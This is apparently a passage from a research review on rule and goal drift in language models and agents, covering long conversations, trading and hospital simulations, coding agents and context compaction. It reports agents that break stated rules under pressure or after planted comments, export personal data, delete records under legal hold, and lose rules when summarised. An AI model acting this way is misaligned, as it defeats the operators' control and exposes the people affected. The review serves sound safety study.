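| Single-shot | 33.2% | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Neutral | 31.3% | 21.4% (3 of 14) |
| Pressure | 53.2% | 36.6% (15 of 41) |
| Checkpointed | 46.6% | 35.7% (10 of 28) |

By the judge's scores, five extra turns alone made no difference to the violation rate, and pressure raised it by about 20 percentage points. Human raters also found far more violations under pressure than in single-shot runs, but they saw only 14 neutral runs, too few to show whether extra turns alone increase violations.

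The message "Continue." may also act as mild pressure, because it prompts the model to elaborate on a proposal that is already complete. Under neutral prompts, the score for unnecessary complexity in Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals rose from 2.0 to 3.3 out of 4.

Kruthof had Opus score every turn for two of the models to see when the scores fell. For Flash-Lite, the share of proposals scoring below 4 was 42% at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5. The first request for more novelty therefore caused most of the increase. If the rule had faded with conversation length, the share should have risen more gradually. GPT-5.4 received identical requests, and its share never exceeded 21%.

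Pressure didn't have this effect in every setting. In a pilot on coding tasks, Flash-Lite failed in 19 of 20 single-shot runs and 16 of 20 runs with pressure, so the failures came from the task or the model's general ability.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage argues that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation goes on, but continue to obey requirements. In Gamage's experiment, models investigated a fault in a web application and read a policy file at turn 2. The file contained eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. The request was the same whichever turn it came at.

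Gamage recorded results for each rule for four of the twelve models. The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed selected rules when the context contained no extra tool descriptions. Each percentage is based on about 30 trials.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
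| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: no first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with an audit marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
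| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The evidence for a general difference between prohibitions and requirements is weak, because most of the decline in compliance was on the bullet-point rule. Qwen and Nemotron stayed at 90% compliance or above on the other four prohibitions, though Mistral also lost much of its compliance with the ban on code blocks. Qwen often failed to add the audit marker, which is a requirement, even at turn 5. The bullet-point rule also isn't a pure prohibition, because the policy file required numbered lists as well.

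DriftBench suggests the opposite. Of eight types of constraint, prohibitions were the least likely to fail. Under pressure, proposals stretched or broke 3.6% of prohibitions, compared with 25.7% of limits on resources such as money. A language model sorted the constraints into types, and only seven were resource limits, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The pattern in the model's own replies could explain Gamage's results better than the type of rule does. A model that has put the incident number in every reply has many examples to copy, much like the obedient conversations in VerIFY. If it used bullet points at turn 10, it may copy those at turn 16. Gamage acknowledges that such copying could inflate the measured decay, and suggests testing late turns with a history free of violations.

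The extra tool descriptions, which added roughly 10,000 tokens to the context, partly test whether dilution caused the decay. With them, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 50% instead of 73%, but from turn 10 onwards it was the same as without them or within ten points. If length alone caused the decline, the extra tokens should have made it clearly worse. In Gamage's pooled result, however, failures rose with token count, so the cause may vary by model.

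### When reminders help

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before the turn at which a model's compliance falls below half, estimated at turn 10.6 for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. Gamage does not report testing this, and the thresholds may not carry over to other contexts. For example, with the extra tool descriptions, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule was already 10% at turn 5.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing and content of reminders. In 1,200 conversations, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four LLM judges used a clinical questionnaire to rate, from 0 to 54, how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms.

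Reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder was a two-sentence prompt to remember the persona, the complete persona description, or a correction from a separate monitoring model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote instructions about the differences.

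| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence prompt | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence prompt | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

All groups started at about 27, so every kind of reminder slowed the decline but none stopped it. Sending reminders only after drift had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with a median of five for the two-sentence prompt and four for the full persona, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

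The specific corrections worked best, but the monitor used the same questionnaire items that determined the final score, so the corrections may have improved the models' scores without making the persona more convincing overall. A score may also fall without the persona weakening, for example because a student has already described the symptoms and moved on to another subject.

The reminders' effects wore off quickly. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across four-turn intervals that included a full-persona reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals that didn't. Part of this gap comes from the steep drop at the start of every conversation, before any reminders. For a student with moderate symptoms, the two-sentence prompt had no statistically significant benefit.

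Even with reminders, a model's compliance also depends on whether its earlier replies followed the rule. Robinette and colleagues repeated the rule in every user message, including the test question. For Llama 3 70B at 50 turns, this raised compliance from 78% to 85% when earlier replies had followed the rule and from 16% to 31% when they had broken it. When every earlier reply followed a rule that was never stated, the model complied 59% of the time, more than when the rule was repeated in every message but earlier replies had broken it.

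Reminding a model of a rule can even reduce compliance. When Robinette and colleagues responded to each of Gemma 7B's violations with an explanation of the error, a corrected reply and the rule itself, compliance with the security and alignment rules fell from 61% to 44% in 10-turn conversations. They attribute the drop to repetition of the forbidden words, which seems to have made the small model more likely to use them.

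In DriftBench, the benefit of reflecting on the brief depended on the model. In the published scores, the knows-but-violates rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Sonnet, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama. Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder, where a second model named any constraint the proposal had broken. This clearly helped only one of the four models tested, Flash-Lite, whose rate fell from 76% to 50%. Specific corrections are therefore less reliable than the persona experiment suggests, at least while the user keeps asking for changes that make the rules harder to follow.

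### Forgetting as an explanation

In DriftBench, the restatement probes show that models could still retrieve their rules. The only scores below 80% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers had hit a length limit. With a higher limit, its average accuracy rose from 81% to 100%. The conversations were also short, filling at most 6.3% of a model's context window.

The models also listed the rules in the same message as the proposals that departed from them. For five of the models, a judge that checked constraints one by one found 282 cases of a stretched or broken constraint in the pressure and checkpointed runs. The model's closing checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223, sometimes with a hedge. It never marked the constraint as unmet. Some of the 282 cases may be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 reread 50 of them without seeing the judge's verdict,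 and found a departure in six, no departure in 19 and too little information to decide in 25.

Models can also disregard a system-prompt rule at the very start of a conversation if the user's request contradicts it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with a formatting rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's first message, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. When given only one of the rules, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

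It is harder to exclude a weaker kind of forgetting, in which the rule remains available but has less influence as the context grows. This would explain why restating a rule often helps. The obedient conversations in VerIFY give the best estimate of the effect's size, because the earlier replies contain no violations to copy and the user applies no steady pressure. Between 10 and 50 turns, compliance in those conversations fell by 5 to 6 points in three models and by 14 in Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3 70B, compliance also fell by about 6 points when the rule appeared in every message, so distance from the rule cannot fully explain even this small loss.

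DriftBench's six turns and VerIFY's 5,000 tokens are short by current standards. Rules could lose more influence over hundreds of turns. At the lengths tested, the user's requests and the model's own earlier replies account for more of the failures than forgetting the rules does.

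## Experiments on agents given long tasks

Agents' tasks often run far longer than the conversations in VerIFY and DriftBench, and because agents act through tools, breaking a rule can mean deleting a file or leaking a customer list. Several groups have tested agents over contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, with the instructions kept in the context. Models released in 2025 mostly kept to an assigned goal despite pressure from simulated emails and news. They did worse when their history contained actions that served a different goal, or when the assigned goal conflicted with values from their training.

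### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

Arike and colleagues gave each model the job of portfolio manager at a fictional fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget, read news and emails, and bought or sold stocks. Every stock served either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the researchers could measure goal drift by the agent's trades rather than its stated aims.

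The pressure came from articles about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. No message contained an instruction to change the agent's goal. Once an agent started buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the new strategy.

The researchers calculated one drift score for purchases and another for failures to sell. If the wrong stocks make up 50% of the final portfolio, compared with 10% in the baseline run, the second score is 0.4.

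The four models tested, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, purchase scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when a few extra sentences told the agent that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other. Some of the original drift may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to maximise profit might still take shareholders' environmental concerns into account.

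A harder test first gave the agent a temporary goal. For example, it had to grow the fund to $5 billion, notice on its own when it had done so, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some longer than 100,000 tokens, although it occasionally left old holdings unsold. The other models were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right ones.

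### Copying earlier behaviour

Longer temporary phases caused more drift. To find out why, Arike and colleagues edited the agents' histories. They first replaced the whole phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents then drifted much less than with the real history in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt explained little of the drift.

Next they restored the user messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with each model's original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift in the scoring. The result therefore does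 not show that imitation makes agents pursue the competing goal.

The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when it continued its own history, but it bought some when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they fit the copying that Robinette and colleagues found in conversations.

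These models are now old. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare newer models, because the best model they tested already showed almost no drift.

### Newer models that inherit a drifting history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with five newer models. They tested two of these with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. They also changed the score to reflect the whole portfolio at each quarter, so that an agent could return to zero by correcting its mistakes. All seven versions scored at or near zero through 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

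The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini. In one test, they inherited a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from pursuing profit towards lowering emissions. In another, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and then continued for ten more before the handover. The system prompt still set profit as the current goal, and each new model had ten quarters to correct the portfolio.

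Two more tests involved no handover. In the first, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. In the second, the system prompt set profit as the goal, but the user's first message told the agent to minimise emissions instead.

| Model | Corrected drift inherited from the pressure run | Corrected drift inherited from the temporary-goal run | Adopted the rewritten goal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
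|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% of runs |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | 100% of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | More often than without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, drift usually grew | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
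| Qwen3-235B | No, drift usually grew | Not consistently | No | Third-highest rate |

After the temporary-goal run, most models named the correct goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the old ones. When Qwen3-235B faced the same switch without a handover, it identified two holdings as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell. Since an inherited portfolio starts out full of the wrong stocks, an agent can score badly just by leaving it alone. This is less worrying than buying more of the wrong stocks, as Qwen and the standard Gemini did after the pressure run. All the models in the pressure test inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may partly depend on its details.

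GPT-5 mini corrected the inherited drift consistently only when the system prompt made it explicit that the model's whole budget included money already invested.

How often a model followed the system prompt over the user was a poor guide to how well it resisted drift, though with only seven versions tested, the relationship is uncertain. The two GPT models did both. Qwen had the third-highest rate of following the system prompt but was among the worst at correcting drift, while the Gemini models usually sided with the user yet switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed. These may be different abilities, because the user gives a direct order in the obedience test and nobody gives one in the drift test.

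Inherited histories caused less drift in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. Their goal was to put insured patients first, but they were pressured to put the sickest first. Only Qwen still drifted notably after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had been under pressure. Without a handover, however, the standard Gemini and the thinking version of Claude drifted under pressure, which neither had done in the trading simulation.

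### Coding rules that conflict with trained values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. In one codebase, the system prompt required agents to export customer records with names and contact details intact, and stated that the company was authorised to do so. The opposite version required them to anonymise every record. The other two pairs of rules concerned writing test passwords into the code and rechecking a user's login before each payment.

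In half of the experiments, the code included comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties. The researchers ran each combination ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They shuffled the tasks in every run so that later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. A program checked each piece of code for violations.

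GPT-5 mini changed the most. When a rule told it not to recheck logins and comments argued for security, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. An LLM judge that counted only deliberate violations found a rate of 0% on the first task and 100% by the ninth. GPT-5 mini almost always broke a rule requiring raw customer data when comments argued for privacy, but never did so without comments. Haiku also drifted towards privacy in that experiment. Both models increasingly left out required passwords when comments warned against them. When the rules instead required privacy or security and the comments argued against it, the two models almost never broke the rules.

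Grok, by contrast, followed most of its rules, but when told to anonymise records, it often exported raw data after reading comments that exporting it would improve the company's machine-learning models. It was open about this in its messages to the user.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values learned in training. In their view, a comment about a security risk supports a preference that GPT-5 mini and Haiku already have, so less pressure is enough to override a rule that opposes security. They suggest that Grok may have had less safety training. Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that their emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. But the comments on the two sides necessarily differed, and a warning about legal penalties may be more persuasive than a remark about accuracy, whatever the model's values.

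The number of tasks alone doesn't explain most of the increase, because violations stayed rare in most of the 12-task runs without comments. As the runs with comments went on, the agent read more arguments against the rule and had more of its own earlier violations to copy. The experiment cannot separate these two influences.

### Whether this drift is a loss of safety

GPT-5 mini's rising violation rate counts as in-context decay, but its code became safer because it rechecked logins before moving money. In the emergency-room simulation, "drift" meant treating critically ill patients before insured patients with minor complaints. Many people would consider the assigned goal, rather than the drift, harmful.

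These departures could therefore be safety training that persisted despite a bad instruction. Developers want some trained behaviour to persist in this way, since a system prompt should not be able to make a model help with a crime. But the timing fits this explanation poorly. If GPT-5 mini's trained values took priority over the rule, it should have objected at the first task, but it complied at first and departed from the rule later.

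The agents also broke the rule in the code they wrote, rather than declining the work. Saebo and colleagues counted a refusal as neither compliance nor violation, so the high violation rates come from agents that continued the task without following the rule. A company with a lawful reason to export its data could not rely on such an agent. An attacker who can edit the code could also add a fake security warning to stop the agent from following legitimate instructions.

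The rule clearly had less effect on the agents' behaviour in these experiments, whichever direction they drifted. Whether an agent also became more dangerous depends on what it did instead of following the rule. Grok broke its rule and also became more dangerous, since it exposed personal data. An average drift rate that combines the two directions would be a poor measure of safety.

### Refusals in very long contexts

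In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested refusals learned in training, which do not depend on a rule in the context. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud, with simulated tools. They inserted up to 200,000 tokens of random text after each task description. They used the version of the tasks with step-by-step instructions so that the models could complete them.

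| Model | Refusal rate on harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly stable, with a rise near its context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

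The paper gives two figures for Grok's final refusal rate. The abstract gives about 10%, but the main text reports that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%.

With padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok less often, so these results do not support a general rule that long contexts weaken refusals. Grok did not complete more harmful tasks despite refusing less, because its ability to do the tasks also collapsed. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may reflect confusion more than caution. It refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its performance got even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

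The timing of refusals may matter more than their number, because an agent that gathers information for a fraud and then declines the final step has already done part of the work. Some agents refused only after making at least one tool call, and the share of these delayed refusals grew with context length, especially for Grok.

Random text is also a poor substitute for an agent's real history. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, using actual tool outputs. The agents refused harmful requests less often as outputs accumulated. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures to refuse by an average of 7.6%, so distance from the request seems to have contributed, but most of the failures remained.

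### Violation rates during ordinary work

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much compliance falls per step without any pressure on the agent. The study covered 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which a configuration file told the agent to start every function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular comment. In the main set of sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each function written. At that rate, compliance would drop from 80% to about 69% after ten more functions.

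The decline varied by file type and task. When the agent built a dashboard, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 66% for the next twelve and 14% for functions 16 to 23. Compliance stayed high in page and layout files, and a task to add a login system showed no overall decline. The length of the configuration file and the rule's position in it had no detectable effect. The rule was a harmless formatting requirement, and McMillan had not planned to test for a decline but noticed it during the analysis.

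Shen and colleagues tested rules with real consequences, such as asking for approval before deleting emails. With GPT-5.5, unsafe actions became common only when the history was long and nobody restated the rule. The same was true of four other large models. With a long history, these four finished the task unsafely in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs when the rule was not restated and in 0.2% to 2.9% when it was. For a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the rates were 31.1% and 2.5%. A simple prompt reminder lowered the small model's rate only to 28.0%, but software that retrieved and restated the relevant rule lowered it to 4.3%.

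Length mattered here, although distance from the system prompt had mattered little in the trading simulation. This may be because the trading agents applied the same goal every quarter, while Shen and colleagues' agents had to connect an old rule with a task that the user resumed after dozens of unrelated turns.

Unsafe actions also accumulate over a run when the user is hostile. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated attacker adapted its requests to the agent's replies. The share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did something unsafe rose from 12% with one turn to 33% with eight and 41% over the full run, which averaged about 15 turns across the benchmark. This rise is not evidence that safety behaviour fades, because 64% of runs would have failed by the eighth turn if every turn had carried the same 12% risk as the first. The risk per turn may have fallen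 only because the most vulnerable scenarios failed first.

Pressure to finish a task can make agents break rules more often, even when a longer context isn't the cause. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a database below a size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. The researchers then told the agents not to stop until they had finished, and repeated the message up to six times if an agent tried to stop. Across four models, violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs. OpenAI has described a similar case involving its own long-running model. Some of the increase in the study may have occurred because agents that would have stopped safely had up to six more chances to break the rule.

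Under the same pressure, the three open-weight models broke the rule much less often when a simulated user kept asking them to justify what they had just done. They broke it in 41.7% of runs with this supervision, compared with 68.8% when working alone and 65.3% when the user instead told them "I trust you". The 41.7% rate was close to the 38.9% without the added pressure.

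## What happens to rules when an agent's history is summarised

The agents in the previous experiments kept their instructions in context throughout. But when an agent works for hours, compaction often replaces its older history with a summary that may leave out a rule.

### How compaction works

The software that runs an agent, often called a scaffold, counts the tokens in the context after each model turn and starts a compaction when the count reaches a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. Some developers compact much sooner, because models tend to become less accurate as their context grows. According to *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic recommends thresholds as low as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

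The scaffold then prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. Anthropic's standard prompt lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned as things to include, and does not mention rules. The prompt in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lists six things to include, one of which is constraints that should persist. Another prompt, called Pi, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

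Finally, the scaffold clears the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some scaffolds also keep the last few turns word for word. The agent can still read any files it has saved, but it loses the user's original messages, the tool results and its own earlier reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by an average factor of 182, to a few hundred tokens. Summaries of longer histories were not much longer, so they had less room for each part of the history. The next compaction summarises the first summary along with the newer history, so a rule that has dropped out stays out unless someone states it again or the agent finds it in a file.

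Some developers now train models to write these summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train summary writing and task execution together, which raised one open model's score on a coding benchmark by 6.6 points. Developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, this training does not reward the model for keeping a rule in the summary unless the rule helps it finish.

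### Violations after a single compaction

In the *Governance Decay* experiments, Chen built short office sessions around nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each rule appeared early in its session, outside the system prompt. After some routine work, the user asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, and a program checked the agent's tool call. Seven models did each task three times in each condition.

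| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did the forbidden task more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary presented the task as unfinished but left out the reason not to do it. But each model had only 27 runs per condition, and DeepSeek's difference, 16 violations after compaction versus 10 without the rule, could be due to chance.

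The violations came almost entirely from runs in which the summary had lost the rule. An LLM judge checked whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted histories from five of the models. Some of these histories contained planted text meant to get the rule left out. None of the 90 agents whose summary still contained the rule broke it, compared with 38% of the 315 whose summary did not. The 38% figure is well below 100% partly because models often avoid the forbidden action even when they are not given the rule, as the "no rule" column shows.

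Chen also tested whether the length of the history could explain the failures. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. Chen's main experiment used a tight word limit for summaries. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. GLM-5.1's perfect record did not hold with LangMem, a ready-made summarising component, where it broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

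### The summariser, the type of rule and where it is stated

To separate the effect of the summary from that of the agent, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue from it. This test used only the five company-specific rules, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
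| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summariser and the agent affected violation rates. The average rate in the table ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. This supports a weaker version of Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failures. GLM did well in the main experiment mostly because of its own summaries. It broke the rule in 53% of runs when it continued from either of the other models' summaries.

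Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company-specific rules but by only 6 points for four general safety norms. The largest rise, 67 points, was for a rule that emails must be in English. Violations did not rise for the rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off security logs. Models learn in training to refuse requests like these, whereas a spending limit or a list of approved server regions exists only in the context.

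The effect also depends on where the rule is stated. In a test of three models with the company-specific rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation word for word also prevented violations, because that turn contained the rule. When only the most recent turns were kept, violations occurred in 38% of runs.

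### How many rules survive

Chen's sessions were only a few thousand tokens long. Wang and colleagues used histories of 100,000 tokens or more from chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. They added one of 15 rules, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf, to the first user message and checked whether the rule was still there after compaction. The eight compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the rules. Two of these methods did not write summaries and lost nearly every rule. The other six kept an average of about 23%.

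Results varied widely around that average. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in research tasks but only 7% in chats. Each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so it changed subject more often than most real conversations do, and the rule had little to do with most of what followed.

Rules survived more often when the history was shorter and when the rule came later. For one summariser working on tool-use sessions, moving the rule from the first user message to the last raised survival from 36% to 80%. Labelling a rule as important or repeating it also helped. Telling the summariser in its prompt to preserve every lasting rule raised survival in chats from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, but most rules were still lost.

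Salle and colleagues studied stronger models doing harder work. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has several hours to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The user's first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After each compaction, an LLM judge counted how many of the three rules were missing from the summary. The average was 0.92 after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. These figures are probably slightly low, because when a human checked 110 summaries, most disagreements were over rules that the judge had counted as present and the human considered missing.

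The first compaction removed 31% of the rules, but the next nine each removed only about 7% of the remaining rules on average. About one of the original three rules was left after the tenth. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, only 3 × (2/3)^10, or about 0.05, would have been left.

A rule that makes it into a summary may be easier to keep because the next summary draws on that short text. But differences between models could also produce the slowdown in Bogdanov and colleagues' pooled data. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models also tended to compact more often. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and Opus about five, so the later averages come mainly from models that were already dropping more rules. Within a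 single run, the loss after the first compaction may therefore be even slower than the averages suggest.

### Why task scores can hide the loss

The loss of rules was hard to detect from the agents' scores. When Salle and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, which made compaction far more frequent, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a benchmark that involves replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 at the higher thresholds to 0.38 at the lowest. The rules against cheating were only in the conversation, while the agents' progress was stored in files they could reread after compaction. Salle and colleagues attribute the generally stable scores to these files.

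The results of *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation, although they show far more damage to performance. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, compacted its history to 10% of its length partway through each task, and had it continue. The agent finished only 57% of the tasks on average, even though it kept the original task instructions. Some of these failures may only be delays, because the agent was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed.

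The damage from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web searches, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three-quarters through. In coding tasks, where progress was saved in files, success rose from 64% to 86% between the same two points. A coding agent that picked up the saved files at the three-quarter point without a summary still succeeded 72% of the time.

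### Losses in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 user constraints from the conversations before compaction. The summaries preserved 81% of them. They dropped only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change or do. A second judge from another developer counted 24.5% of all constraints as dropped, instead of 19%, but found the same broad pattern.

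The overall survival rate is far higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. The users' constraints concerned the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues added theirs to unrelated histories. The judge in the real sessions also counted a constraint as surviving if a reader could infer it from the summary, while Wang and colleagues required a stated instruction. The summarisers probably mattered too, because most of Wang and colleagues' methods used smaller models, and none preserved more than 29% of the constraints even when tested on 126 that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

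A summary can also keep a rule but change what it permits. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, because a summary can still read like a rule while allowing more than the original did. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. About 90% of the summary failures they found were omissions, so distortions like this seem to be less common, but they are easier to miss if a judge checks only whether the summary mentions the rule.

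### When a missing rule leads to a violation

In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped rules had no bearing on anything the agent did afterwards. Among the rules that did come up, the agent broke 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Both differences could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping rules caused violations. In 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the agent first broke a rule before any compaction, so a dropped rule can't have caused that first violation.

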